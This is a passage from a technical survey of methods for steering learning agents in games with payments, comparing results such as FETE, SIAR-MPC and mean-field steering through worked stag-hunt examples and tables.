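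This works in theory if a short stretch of recent behaviour reveals the agents' current policies. Huang and colleagues assume this without testing it separately, though the assumption is plausible with 256 episodes per round on nine squares. Zhang and colleagues proved that a designer who sees only the moves made can need very large payments. The two results are compatible because Zhang's proof concerns agents who may respond in any way that keeps their regret low, whereas Huang's designer had practised in simulation on agents who learned in the same way as the ones it steered.

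### A final policy or a long-run average

Huang and colleagues guarantee the agents' policies after a set number of rounds, while Zhang and colleagues guarantee their average behavior over a long run. After 500 rounds, for two agents with a regret bound of √T, the general no-regret rule for one-shot games only ensures a directness gap of at most 1.2, out of a possible 2. Natural policy gradient learners reach the exact chosen policies in the same number of rounds, but the designer has to know their learning rule.

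A guarantee about the final policy does not cover what happens afterwards. The construction can reach targets that are not equilibria, such as (H, G), where one agent hunts and the other gathers. If the designer brings the hunter to a hunting probability of 0.99 and the gatherer to 0.01, and then stops paying, the hunter's probability falls back to 0.5 after about 240 rounds with α = 0.01. If the target is (H, H), the agents stay near it without further payment.

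The more natural measure of cost also depends on the setting. A government that subsidises a new technology for five years would care about the total cost over that period, as Huang and colleagues do. An online platform whose users never stop learning would care more about whether the average payment goes to zero. Huang and colleagues describe the two sets of results as complementary and not directly comparable.

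### Steering through one's own moves

A participant in the game can sometimes steer the others without paying anyone. Much of the research on such steering is about how much the steering player can earn. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies how one player can steer a no-regret learner towards the Stackelberg outcome, which is the best the player could get by committing to a strategy and letting the other respond. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, ask instead which policies the learner can be made to adopt.

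Their learners use the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm. Each learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and chooses the mix of actions that maximises this total minus a penalty, the regulariser. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamics. The totals summarise the entire past, but as long as every action has a positive probability, the current mix determines all the differences between the totals. These learners are therefore Markovian as well.

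With one learner, the controlling player can move it from any fully mixed strategy to any other exactly when two conditions hold:

- the controller has a strategy that uses all its actions and makes the learner indifferent between its own;
- by varying its strategy, the controller can change the differences between the learner's payoffs in every direction.

While the controller plays the indifference strategy, the learner's policy does not change. Small departures from that strategy push the policy in one direction or another. If no indifference strategy exists, or if it never uses one of the controller's actions, some changes to the learner's policy are irreversible.

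The stag hunt satisfies both conditions, since a player who hunts with probability 2/3 makes its partner indifferent between hunting and gathering, and can push it either way by hunting more or less often. If the partner starts as a coin-tosser with α = 0.01 and the controller always hunts, the partner passes the threshold of 2/3 after about 70 rounds. Until then the controller would have earned more by gathering, but it gives up only about 17 in total. A designer who used a plain bonus of 1 to get two coin-tossers past the same threshold would give out about 110 in rewards.

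In the prisoner's dilemma, a controller cannot steer the learner towards cooperation through its own moves alone. Defecting earns the learner 2 more than cooperating if the controller cooperates and 1 more if the controller defects, so either move pushes the learner towards defection, and cooperating pushes it faster. Threats to retaliate do not help, because the learner treats its payoffs as given and ignores its own influence on the controller.

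Rock-paper-scissors is steerable because the controller can make the learner indifferent by playing each action a third of the time. Zhang, Du and Dong change one payoff, so that the learner earns 3 when both players choose scissors. The controller can now make the learner indifferent only by playing rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. If the learner follows the replicator dynamics, the controller can lower the ratio of the learner's share of rock to the geometric mean of its other two shares, but can never raise it.

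Several learners are harder to steer than one, because each of the controller's moves affects all of them. Zhang, Du and Dong give two sets of sufficient conditions for steering them. The first requires the controller to have a strategy that makes every learner indifferent among its actions, whatever the learners are doing. The controller can then alternate between pushes to move the learners in directions that no single push could, much as a driver shifts a car sideways by alternating between steering and reversing. In one example, a controller with three actions, and so only two independent ways to vary its mixed strategy, can steer three learners to any combination of mixed strategies.

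The second applies when the learners move in closed cycles while the controller plays all its actions equally often. For instance, two learners might play matching pennies with payoffs that depend on the controller's move. The controller does not need to hold them still, because the cycle always brings them back. In both cases, the controller must also be able to push the learners in every direction by combining its moves. These results show that the controller can steer the learners to a target in continuous time, with no limit on how long it takes or how much it gives up on the way.

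## Steering when the agents' learning rule is unknown

A designer who does not know how the agents learn has to find out while steering them. A government, for example, cannot return a population to its starting point after a subsidy fails and try a different one. Huang and colleagues therefore give the designer a single run of T rounds with the real agents.

Even watching the agents without paying them can make them harder to steer. Suppose the two coin-tossers in the stag hunt follow natural policy gradient with α = 0.01, and the designer spends the first 100 rounds measuring how fast they learn. Their probability of hunting falls from 0.5 to about 0.32. A bonus of 1 for hunting lowers the threshold for hunting only to 1/3, so it would have worked at the start but now fails.

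The designer also needs some prior idea of what the learning rule might be. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* proves that a player who knows only that a learner has vanishing regret, and does not know its payoffs, cannot steer it to the Stackelberg outcome. Steering becomes possible for narrower classes of learner. Huang and colleagues narrow the possibilities with a finite list of candidate rules, while Canyakmaz and colleagues use general conditions on how self-interested agents behave.

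### One strategy for all the candidates

Write F for the list of candidate rules and |F| for their number. The designer has a simulator of each candidate and can run it as often as it likes. Before meeting the real agents, it uses the simulators to find the strategy that maximises

(1/|F|) · Σ over f in F of E_f[β · η(π_T₊₁) − Σₜ C(πₜ, uₜ)]

As with a known rule, the expression in brackets is β times the score of the agents' final policies, minus the total payments. E_f is its expected value if the agents follow rule f. Averaging over the list gives every candidate equal weight.

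A steering strategy for an unknown learning rule must depend on history, unlike one for a known rule. The designer distinguishes between candidate rules by how quickly the agents' policies changed and what rewards the agents were responding to, and can't determine either from the current policies alone.

The designer fixes its strategy before the run, including how to respond to the agents' behavior, much as a doctor might plan to continue a treatment if the patient improves within a week and to double the dose otherwise. *MERMAIDE* (2023) had already trained a designer of this kind, using two neural networks with memory. One predicts an agent's next action, and the other chooses how to change the agent's rewards.

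Huang and colleagues prove two properties of the best strategy. The first extends the guarantee on the steering gap for a known rule. If some strategy keeps the gap to at most ε/|F| whichever candidate is true, the best strategy keeps it to at most ε + ε′ under every candidate. This requires β to be at least |F| times the earlier minimum of U_max·N·H·T/ε′. The factor |F| is needed because the objective controls only the average gap, and a single candidate could have a gap |F| times the average if the others had none. For ten agents in a one-step game, with 500 rounds, a cap of 1, an ε′ of 0.1 and 59,049 candidates (the number in one of the experiments), β would have to be at least about 3 billion.

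The second property is Pareto optimality, which means that no other strategy can reduce the gap or the cost under one candidate without increasing the gap or the cost under that candidate or another. This requirement is weak. If the agents give every action a positive probability, any reward costs something, so the strategy of never paying is also Pareto optimal.

These guarantees assume that the agents' true learning rule is on the list, and that the designer knows the game and sees the agents' policies after every round.

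A strategy with a small gap exists if the designer can identify the rule early and still has time to steer, which is possible for natural policy gradient learners once their rule is known. To identify the rule, the designer needs rewards to which the candidates respond differently. Let ζ be the smallest squared Hellinger distance between any two candidates' predictions under such rewards. (This distance runs from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.) The number of rounds needed to identify the rule with probability 1 − δ is then at most of order

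log(|F|/δ) / ζ

Doubling the list therefore adds only a fixed number of rounds, but candidates that behave almost identically take a long time to separate.

### A few candidates: steering by belief

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so training a strategy on whole histories soon becomes impractical. When there are few candidate learning rules, the designer can replace the history with a belief, which is the probability of each candidate given everything observed so far. With two candidates, the belief is a single number. A strategy that uses the agents' current policies and the belief can do as well as one that uses the whole history.

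Huang and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt. The agents followed natural policy gradient. Their learning rate varied randomly, with a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The designer did not know which mean was correct but saw one sample of the learning rate every round. Suppose the designer initially considers the two means equally likely, then sees a rate of 1.1. That value is 2.3 times as likely under the higher mean, so the probability of the higher mean rises from 50% to 70%.

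The experiment compared the belief-based strategy with two others, each trained as if one of the means were certain. A strategy succeeds if the final total payoff is within 0.01 of the maximum of 10, which requires both agents to hunt with a probability of about 99.9%. The results are averages over 25 starting points and five training runs.

| Strategy | Slower learners (mean 0.7): success | Cost | Faster learners (mean 1.0): success | Cost |
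|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slower learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Tuned to faster learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Belief-based | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The strategy tuned to faster learners usually fails to steer slower ones, and the strategy tuned to slower learners pays faster ones 46% more than necessary. The belief-based strategy avoids most of these failures and most of the overpayment.

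However, a designer who cares most about the gap would do better to assume that the agents are slow. If both means are equally likely, this cautious strategy succeeds 99.5% of the time at an average cost of 9.4, while the belief-based strategy succeeds 93% of the time at an average cost of 8.3. In principle, the best belief-based strategy cannot score worse on the objective, because one option is to ignore the belief and use the cautious strategy. In practice, training was unstable, and Huang and colleagues kept the version with the smallest gap. They also varied β with the belief, from 20 when the agents seemed fast to 70 when they seemed slow, whereas the theory uses one fixed value.

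The printed learning rates and costs are probably not on the same scale as in the earlier stag hunt experiment, where α was 0.01. With rates near 1, agents would settle within a few dozen of the 500 rounds, and six of the 25 starting points would lead to joint hunting without any steering, which would make a 13% success rate hard to explain. That rate makes sense if the actual learning rates were much smaller and the slower learners ran out of time before reaching 99.9%.

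The experiment also makes learning about the agents easy. The designer sees samples of the learning rate whatever rewards it offers, so it never has to choose between steering the agents well and learning more about them. About 22 samples are enough to tell the two means apart with 99% confidence.

### Many candidates: exploring first

With thousands of candidates, the belief itself becomes too large to use. Huang and colleagues then split the run into two phases, in a method they call First-Explore-Then-Exploit (FETE):

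1. For a fixed number of rounds, the designer offers rewards that it has chosen, with the help of the simulators, to make the true rule as easy as possible to identify.
2. It picks the candidate under which the observed behaviour was most likely.
3. It trains a strategy for that candidate, as if it were certainly correct, and uses it for the remaining rounds.

Only the first phase, exploration, may need to depend on history, and it is short. In exchange, the designer gives up the two guarantees of the full objective. The method still works with high probability if exploration lasts long enough to identify the agents' learning rule.

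In the test, ten agents each chose between actions A and B, and the designer wanted all of them to choose A. The agents had no rewards of their own and started out choosing A a third of the time. Some were "avaricious": if their expected payment V rose above a threshold λ, they learned more slowly, which could prolong the payments. Each agent's learning rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of

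1.5 − k · max(0, V − λ)

with negative rates counted as zero. The factor k was 1 at first and 10 once the agent chose A more than half the time. (The paper prints the same condition for both values, presumably by mistake.) The threshold could be 0.25, 0.75 or infinite, and an infinite threshold describes an ordinary agent. Three possibilities for each of ten agents make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates.

Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.75 already chooses A most of the time. At an expected payment of 0.75, it learns at full speed. At an expected payment of 1, the cap in this experiment, its mean rate is 1.5 − 10 · 0.25 = −1, and it practically stops learning. Raising the payment from 0.75 to 1 would speed up an ordinary agent, so the designer has to know which kind of agent it is paying.

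Small rewards cannot distinguish an avaricious agent from an ordinary one, because the two behave identically below the avaricious agent's threshold. Random rewards between 0 and 1 are not much better, because at the agents' starting policies the expected reward exceeds 0.75 in only 14% of rounds. The trained exploration strategy identified the agents with nearly 100% accuracy after about 30 rounds, while random exploration needed more than 300.

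*Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) similarly uses payments to infer an agent's type. In one experiment, two types of agent cross a grid to reach a goal that is worth twice as much to one type as to the other. The designer chooses side payments that make the two types behave differently, then compares how likely each type would be to make the observed moves.

Huang and colleagues next gave each method 30 rounds to explore and 470 to steer. They tested three cases: all agents with a threshold of 0.75, all ordinary, and five of each. None included the lowest threshold. FETE's gap and cost were close to those of a designer who knew the agents' types from the start. Replacing its exploration with random rewards made the gaps much larger.

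The list of candidates was also easier to search than its length suggests. The agents' types were independent, so the designer could keep a separate belief about each agent, which takes 30 probabilities instead of 59,049. The designer again saw a sample of every agent's learning rate in each round. Agents whose rules depend on one another would be harder to identify.

The designer can explore while steering. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a planner who does not know the agents' preferences. It adds up the planner's tracking error over all rounds. If this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average error approaches zero, so the planner cannot keep experimenting heavily forever.

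A list of candidate rules can also stand in for an infinite family if every rule in the family is close to one on the list, but the errors add up over the run. If a listed rule can misjudge the probabilities of the next policies by ε₀, the expected final score after T rounds can be off by T · ε₀ times the highest possible score. To keep this error within 1% of the highest possible score over 500 rounds, ε₀ must be at most 0.00002, which may require a very long list. Huang and colleagues suggest neural networks as a broad family when the designer knows little about the agents, but note that their exploration method would then be inefficient. Agents who remember only their last few policies and rewards fit the framework if the designer treats that history as part of the current state.

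### Fitting a learning rule to a few observations

Canyakmaz and colleagues' method, SIAR-MPC, does not need a list. It estimates an equation for the agents' behaviour from a few observations, then uses it to plan incentives. It builds on the method in *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras, 2023), which typically uses five samples from one short run but does not include incentives. Both methods assume that the payoffs are known. Sakos and colleagues argue that a policymaker could learn them beforehand by questioning the agents.

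In the first phase, the designer offers small random incentives. At a few moments it records the agents' action probabilities, the incentives on offer and how fast the probabilities are changing. It then looks for the polynomials that best predict these speeds, subject to two conditions:

- The predicted probabilities must remain valid. They always add up to one, and an action with probability zero cannot become less likely.
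- Each agent must move in a direction that does not lower its own expected payoff, if the others' behaviour stays the same.

Without these conditions, the designer's four samples in the stag hunt would be far too few. A polynomial of degree four in the three incentives the designer can vary and the two agents' hunting probabilities has 126 coefficients.

The conditions remove nearly all of this freedom. Write x for an agent's probability of hunting and D for how much more hunting earns than gathering, with incentives included. By the second condition, x can rise only when D is positive and fall only when D is negative, so its speed must be zero wherever D is zero. D is therefore a factor of the polynomial. An agent that never hunts cannot hunt less, and one that always hunts cannot hunt more. Since incentives can make D positive or negative, both conditions can hold only if the speed is zero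 at x = 0 and at x = 1. This makes x and 1 − x factors as well. D has degree two in the probabilities and incentives together, so a polynomial of degree four has room for nothing else except a constant c:

dx/dt = c · x(1 − x) · D

This is the replicator dynamics with an unknown speed. One informative observation would be enough to find c.

The computer looks for polynomials that it can write in terms of sums of squares, in a form that guarantees the required signs. This is necessary because it cannot check the conditions separately at every combination of probabilities and incentives. Standard optimisation software can solve this version of the problem.

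Canyakmaz and colleagues prove that for any smooth learning rule that satisfies the conditions, some polynomial approximates the rule as closely as desired over a fixed period and nearly satisfies the conditions too. The theorem does not give the number of samples the designer needs to find that polynomial. The proof also shows that a small error in the predicted speeds could lead to an error in the probabilities T · exp(L · T) times as large, where T is the length of the period and L measures how sharply the speeds change with the agents' probabilities. With L = 1 and T = 8, that factor is nearly 24,000.

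The second phase keeps such errors from accumulating. Under model predictive control (MPC), the designer uses the fitted equation to plan a short sequence of incentives, applies only the first one, observes the agents again and makes a new plan. Each plan minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the squared distance between the agents' predicted probabilities and the target;
- the squared size of the incentives;
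- the squared change in the incentives from one step to the next.

The second quantity counts promised payments rather than realised ones, so the method gains no advantage from promises that nobody collects. The designer can also restrict the path the agents take. In one example, the designer steers them to the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies while keeping them out of a chosen region of policies.

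### Tests of SIAR-MPC

Canyakmaz and colleagues compared their method with two others that also use MPC but fit the learning rule differently. One trains a small neural network and penalises it for violating the two conditions. The other uses sparse regression, which fits the data with few terms and does not impose the conditions. The table gives the average distance between the agents' final probabilities and the target over 100 starting points, followed by the accumulated control cost.

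| Game | Samples | SIAR-MPC | Neural network | Sparse regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0.0002; cost 50 | 0.66; cost 1,090 | 0.78; cost 1,270 |
| Matching pennies | 50 | 0.10; cost 226 | 0.20; cost 269 | 0.28; cost 3 × 10⁹ |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 11 | 0.003; cost 27 | 0.10; cost 103 | 0.21; cost 7 × 10³⁴ |

In the stag hunt, each agent gets 4 for a joint hunt, 1 for hunting alone and 3 for gathering. The payoff differences between hunting and gathering are the same as in the earlier stag hunt, so again about 74% of starting points lead to joint gathering without steering. An agent that gathers is at a distance of 1 from the target, so the sparse regression did no better than leaving the agents alone, and the neural network did only slightly better. Canyakmaz and colleagues also tried 50 stag hunts with random payoffs. SIAR-MPC's average final error rose to 0.18 for both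 agents, equivalent to failing completely in nine of the 50 games.

In the rock-paper-scissors game, a small payoff for ties makes the replicator dynamics chaotic. Two almost identical starting points can lead to very different paths, so no fitted equation could predict the agents' behaviour for long. SIAR-MPC still steered the agents to the equilibrium where they play each action a third of the time. It replans repeatedly, so its predictions have to be accurate only for the near future.

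SIAR-MPC had its weakest result among these three games in matching pennies, where the agents followed a different rule, log-barrier dynamics. The equation for this rule divides one polynomial by another, so a polynomial can only approximate it. In a single demonstration, six samples were enough to steer the agents to the target. The comparison over 100 starting points used 50 samples, to be fair to the two methods that depend more on data. SIAR-MPC still finished 0.10 from the target on average.

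The sparse regression's enormous costs cannot come from allowed incentives, which never exceed 2 in size. They probably reflect numerical failures, so they show that the method failed but not how much steering with it would have cost.

No experiment has compared FETE and SIAR-MPC directly. Huang and colleagues tested a version of FETE that took only random exploration from SIAR-MPC and kept FETE's own methods for identifying and steering the agents. They designed the avaricious agents because exploration was fairly easy in the SIAR-MPC paper's games. Small random incentives work well when agents respond smoothly to every change in reward, but they would not reveal an agent whose behaviour changes only when the incentive exceeds a high threshold.

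#### Bonuses and fines

Canyakmaz and colleagues typically draw the first-phase incentives from a normal distribution centred on zero. The designer then fines the agents about as often as it pays them, so small experiments cost it little on average. If it could only give bonuses, it would have to pay for every experiment.

The limits on incentives vary by game. In the stag hunt, incentives lie between 0 and 2, so the designer can only reward agents. The test incentives must also stay within this range, so they cannot average zero. Promising 2 for hunting alone raises that payoff from 1 to 3, which equals the payoff for gathering. This makes hunting dominant, so bonuses are enough in this game.

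In rock-paper-scissors, the incentives lie between −1 and 1, so fines are possible. It is less clear whether matching pennies allows fines, because the paper gives both players the same incentive, between 0 and 1, but also describes the modified game as zero-sum. Both statements can be true only if every incentive is zero. The printed condition for rock-paper-scissors has the same problem. If matching pennies does stay zero-sum, each bonus for one player is an equal fine for the other, and the designer's net payment is always zero. Of the three experiments, only the stag hunt clearly shows that SIAR-MPC can work with non-negative rewards alone.

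## Steering when the game itself is unknown

The designers described so far all knew the game, including those who had to find out how the agents learn. A designer who doesn't know the agents' payoffs cannot work out how much compensation the agents need. In the stag hunt, any promise above 2 for hunting alone makes hunting dominant. A designer who knows only that payoffs lie between 0 and 5 could safely promise 6, and the excess would cost little because agents who both hunt never collect it. But if the target is (H, G), the hunter needs 2 in every round, so a designer who pays 5 wastes 3 each time. The designer needs the payoffs to know which of these situations it faces.

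A designer who doesn't know the transitions may also have to pay agents to explore. In the two-day stag hunt, the agents find the trail only if both hunt on the first day. A designer who doesn't know the trail exists can discover it only by getting both to hunt, which may require paying them. The designer will sometimes pay agents to explore places that turn out not to be worth visiting.

### Steering a large population

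Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, study steering in mean-field games when the game is unknown. A mean-field game models a very large number of interchangeable agents, each of whom responds to how the population is distributed. The population density μ gives the share of agents in each state-action pair at each step. With H steps, S states and A actions, it consists of H·S·A numbers, however many agents there are. By comparison, 100 agents with two actions each have about 10³⁰ joint actions.

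In a simple mean-field version of the stag hunt, each agent meets a random partner, so hunting is the better choice when more than two-thirds of the population hunts.

In Widmer and colleagues' model, an agent's reward can depend on the density, but its next state depends only on its own state and action. In each round, the designer announces steering rewards as a function of the density. These rewards must be non-negative, a condition the paper calls limited liability. Afterwards, the designer sees the density, the path of one randomly chosen agent, and noisy readings of that agent's rewards.

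#### Agents who keep up with a changing target

A designer that is still exploring will sometimes change its target, and agents with vanishing regret may be very slow to follow. Suppose the designer pays 1 per round for the first of two actions during 500 rounds, then switches the payment to the second action for another 500. Agents who use multiplicative weights compare the actions' total past earnings. The first action starts the second half with a lead of 500, so at least half the population keeps choosing it until the end. Yet these agents have almost no regret, because either action alone would have earned 500 over the whole run, and they earned nearly that much in the first half.

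Widmer and colleagues therefore assume that agents have no adaptive regret, which means that their regret is small over every stretch of consecutive rounds:

max over a, b and x of Σₜ₌ₐᵇ [vₜ(x) − vₜ(xₜ)] ≤ AdaReg(T)

Here AdaReg(T) grows more slowly than T. The agents in the example violate this condition, because their regret over the second half alone is at least 250. If agents can see what every action would have earned, a standard conversion gives any no-regret algorithm this property but adds regret of order √(T log T). Agents who play an equilibrium of each round's game automatically have this property.

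#### A reward that needs no model

Suppose first that the agents have no rewards of their own. A designer who does not know the transitions cannot tell which densities are possible, but it can still choose a target policy π. For each state and action, it computes the shortfall

g(s, a) = μ(s)π(a | s) − μ(s, a)

where μ(s) is the share of the population in state s. The shortfall is positive if fewer agents take the action than would do so under π. The steering reward is the action's shortfall minus the average shortfall under π:

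R(s, a) = g(s, a) − Σ over a′ of π(a′ | s) g(s, a′)

The designer then adds the largest absolute value of R to every entry, so that no payment is negative.

Before this last step, an agent who follows π expects a reward of exactly zero in every state, so the designer does not need to know which states π leads to. The population's average expected reward is minus the sum of the squared shortfalls, so following π beats the population's average behaviour by that sum. Agents with little regret cannot miss such a gain for long, so the shortfalls have to shrink.

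If the designer wants everyone to hunt and a share q of the population does, then under the formula the designer pays 2(1 − q) for hunting and nothing for gathering. The hunting payment is 1 when half the population hunts and 0.2 when 90% does. All of the cost comes from the constant that keeps payments non-negative, because without it the agents would on average pay the designer.

#### Exploring by optimism

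The designer also has to find out which policy is best. It records where each action led and keeps every set of transition probabilities consistent with the record, within a margin that narrows as it observes more. From these it picks the model and policy that give the highest utility, and steers the agents towards that policy. For example, a designer who wants agents to reach a market by noon would assume that an untested road leads there and pay agents to take it. The designer loses nothing by trying the road if it does lead to the market, and gives up on it if enough agents end up elsewhere.

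The agents can incur new regret each time the target changes, so the designer changes it only when the number of observations of some combination of step, state and action has doubled. This limits the number of targets, K, to HSA log₂ T. With two steps, three states and two actions, that is at most 239 targets in a million rounds.

#### When agents have rewards of their own

Agents' own rewards can pull them away from the target, so the designer tries to cancel them. If it knew those rewards, it could top up every action to r_max, the highest reward possible, which would leave the agents indifferent, and then add the steering reward R. Instead it must estimate them from the noisy readings. It starts with a family of possible reward functions and keeps those that fit the data well. For each action, let r̄ be the best estimate and w the widest disagreement among the remaining functions. The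 designer pays

R + max|R| + r_max − (r̄ − w)

This is a pessimistic estimate because it treats an action as worth only r̄ − w to the agent. Suppose r_max is 1 and the plausible rewards for an action run from 0.3 to 0.7, with a best estimate of 0.5. Then w is 0.4, so the designer treats the action as worth 0.1 and adds 0.9 to bring it up to 1. If the action is actually worth 0.4, the agent gets 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, compared with 1 for an action whose reward the designer knows exactly.

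The excess reward draws agents towards actions the designer knows little about, which gives the designer the missing data. If the designer instead overestimated an action's own reward and offered too little extra reward, agents might avoid the action, and the designer would never get the data that could correct the mistake.

#### The rates, and what the cost leaves out

The table gives bounds on totals over T rounds. The gap is how much utility the designer loses compared with the best policy, and the cost is the payments to the average agent. L_U measures how sharply the designer's utility can change with the density. D is the error from estimating rewards, which is of order √T for common families such as linear functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column also ignores these factors and assumes that AdaReg(T) is of order √T.

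| What the designer does not know | Total gap | Total cost | Both grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions (best policy known) | L_U √(H³SA·T·AdaReg) | 4H √(T·AdaReg) | T^(3/4) |
| Transitions and best policy | L_U √(H³SA·T·K·AdaReg), plus a term of order √T | 4H √(T·K·AdaReg) | T^(3/4) |
| Agents' rewards as well | L_U √(H³SA·T·(K·AdaReg + D)), plus a term of order √T | top-up + 4H √(T·(K·AdaReg + D)) + D | T^(3/4), apart from the top-up |
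| Its own utility as well | as above, with larger K and a term for estimating utility | as above, with larger K | T^(5/6), apart from the top-up |

The per-round averages therefore shrink as T^(−1/4) in the first three cases, the same rate as under the one-shot rule in a known game. The last case could describe a government that depends on taxing profits it cannot predict. Such a government has to revise its target more often to keep its estimate of its own utility up to date, so the averages shrink more slowly, as T^(−1/6).

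The constants in the payment bound are large. In the game with two steps, three states and two actions, assume the agents have no rewards of their own and their regret over any stretch is at most 4√T. The bound on the average payment is then 7.8 after a million rounds, although the payment rule can never exceed 8, and 1.0 after ten billion rounds. Widmer and colleagues report no experiments, so how far actual payments would fall below these bounds is unknown.

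The top-up is a more serious cost because it need not vanish. In the population stag hunt with r_max = 5, agents who all hunt already earn 5 and need no top-up. If the designer wants everyone to gather, each agent earns 2 and gets a top-up of 3 every round, even though gathering is already an equilibrium without payment. If the designer wants half the population to hunt, the average top-up is 2.25, while a bonus of 0.5 for hunters would make them indifferent between hunting and gathering at an average cost of 0.25. The theorem shows only that the designer's spending beyond the top-up becomes negligible per round. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of offsetting the agents' rewards may be cheaper, but leave finding them to later work.

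### Learning payoffs from reactions to payments

In the mean-field method, the designer gets readings of the agents' rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider a designer who must infer the payoffs from the agents' actions alone. With no-regret learners, the designer can't do this simply by raising the payment for an action until the agent starts choosing it, because earlier payments still influence the agent. An agent whose total reward exceeds that of every fixed action by K can do almost anything for the next K rounds without regret.

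Their solution is to have the designer play against the agent. The agent tries to maximise its payoff plus payment, and the designer tries to minimise that total. With m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the designer chooses payments between 0 and 2 that add up to m. In each round, it lowers each action's payment in proportion to how often the agent chose it, then adjusts all the payments so that they add up to m again. The designer needs to see the agent's choices but not the payoffs.

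In a stag hunt with payoffs divided by 5, an agent whose partner always gathers gets 0 from hunting and 0.4 from gathering. The designer starts by paying 1 for each action. Since the agent prefers gathering, the designer lowers the payment for gathering and raises the payment for hunting. The payments may overshoot and swing back, but their averages approach 1.2 for hunting and 0.8 for gathering, the only payments in the permitted set that make the two actions equally good. The difference of 0.4 equals the agent's original preference for gathering.

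With several agents, the designer must study one at a time, using signals to keep the others' actions fixed. It tells the others which actions to take, promises each of them a reward of 2 for obeying, and sends the agent under study a special signal. It repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions, which makes four phases in the stag hunt. Each agent must have vanishing regret for each signal separately. Otherwise, an agent could build up a surplus in earlier phases and behave unpredictably when the designer studies it.

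#### How long it takes and what remains hidden

For n agents with up to m actions each, M combinations of actions and regret of at most C√T per signal, the number of rounds needed to learn the payoff differences to within ε is of order

(n m³ M³ + n⁴ m⁴ M² C²) / ε²

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and no method can improve on that rate, because an agent who may have regret of C√T can act throughout as if its payoffs differed from the true ones by up to C/(2√T) without the designer being able to tell. The dependence on M can be improved. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and the cube of that is about a billion. Yorulmaz and Başar reduce the number of rounds to order M n³/ε². In games with several moves, their designer learns how much more an agent can expect from one action than from another after reaching a given point in the game.

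In the worst case, the designer has to pay in nearly every round of learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the total payment must then grow in proportion to the number of rounds needed to learn a game with one agent fewer. Their proof adds an agent whose preferred action hides everyone else's payoffs. For example, a landowner might earn 1 by closing the forest, which leaves both stag hunters with nothing whatever they do. The designer then has to pay the landowner at least 1 to keep the forest open in each round in which it wants to learn about the hunters.

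Even with unlimited time and money, a designer could learn only the payoff differences between an agent's own actions. Suppose each stag hunter's payoff fell by 4 whenever its partner hunted. The agents' incentives would stay the same, because neither controls what its partner does. But (H, H) would give each agent 1, while (G, G) would give each 2. A designer who watches only behaviour cannot distinguish this game from the original, so it cannot tell which equilibrium the agents would prefer. The method lets a designer reach an outcome that it values for its own reasons. If its goal is the agents' welfare, it has to find out in some other way which outcomes are better for them.

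#### Steering with the estimates

After the learning phases, the designer computes the best correlated equilibrium with payments for the estimated game by solving a linear program. It then steers the agents towards this equilibrium much as in a known game, but adds 2ε to the obedience bonus ρ to cover errors in the estimates.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues set the length of each learning phase to T^(2/3) rounds and ρ to T^(−1/4). In a million rounds of the stag hunt, the four phases would take 40,000 rounds and ρ would be about 0.03. The learning phases and the remaining errors reduce the designer's average value by an amount of order T^(−1/3), which shrinks faster than the T^(−1/4) lost in steering. Over long runs, therefore, not knowing the payoffs does not slow the designer's convergence to the best achievable value. This conclusion does not cover the factors that depend on the size of the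 game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ask whether a designer could steer without learning every payoff, since many payoffs belong to combinations of actions that nobody wants to reach.

### Taxes and subsidies for agents with hidden costs

Control theorists have studied a similar problem with continuous actions. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of countries that pollute shared waterways. The state is a list of n pollution levels, which changes linearly with each country's efforts to reduce pollution. A country's cost is quadratic in those efforts and in the distance between the pollution levels and the ones it prefers. The planner knows how the efforts affect pollution, but not the countries' preferred levels or how heavily each country weighs pollution and effort.

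Each season, the planner announces a payment rule for each country, with one rate for the pollution levels, another for the country's efforts, and a fixed amount. Payments can be negative or positive, so the planner can tax as well as subsidise. If it knew the countries' costs, it could choose rules that make the social optimum the only equilibrium while taxes and subsidies add up to zero. If payments had to be non-negative, they could add up to zero only if every payment were zero.

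The planner can estimate the costs because each country has balanced them at the margin. Suppose a single country starts with a pollution level of 2, and its effort u lowers the level to 2 − u. Its cost is Ru² + Q(2 − u)², minus a subsidy of 6 per unit of effort, and it chooses u = 1. Then R = Q + 3, which holds for both Q = 0, R = 3 and Q = 1, R = 4. If the planner raised the subsidy to 8, the country would choose u = 1.33 in the first case and u = 1.2 in the second, so the planner can tell the two cases apart only by varying the subsidy.

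The planner therefore adds a small random change to its payments, which shrinks as h^(−γ) with the number of seasons h. It also corrects its estimates for the bias caused by noisy observations, which requires knowing the size of the noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true costs, and that the average excess social cost and the average net budget both go to zero. With the best choice, γ = 1/(4n + 2), the excess cost shrinks over H seasons as H^(−1/(2n+1)) and the net budget as H^(−1/(4n+2)), apart from a very slowly growing factor. Halving the bound on the excess cost takes 32 times as many seasons with two pollution levels (n = 2), and about two million times as many with ten.

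In a simulation with three countries and two pollution levels, the planner's estimates improved steadily, but without random changes they stopped improving at a much larger error. The guarantee covers only the planner's total budget, so one country could pay taxes forever to finance another's subsidies, and it cannot withdraw in this model.

The method in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates between probing and using the current estimate. The paper covers nonlinear games and shows that, under a convexity condition, a payment linear in each agent's own action, plus a fixed amount, is enough to reach the social optimum.

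### What each designer must know and observe

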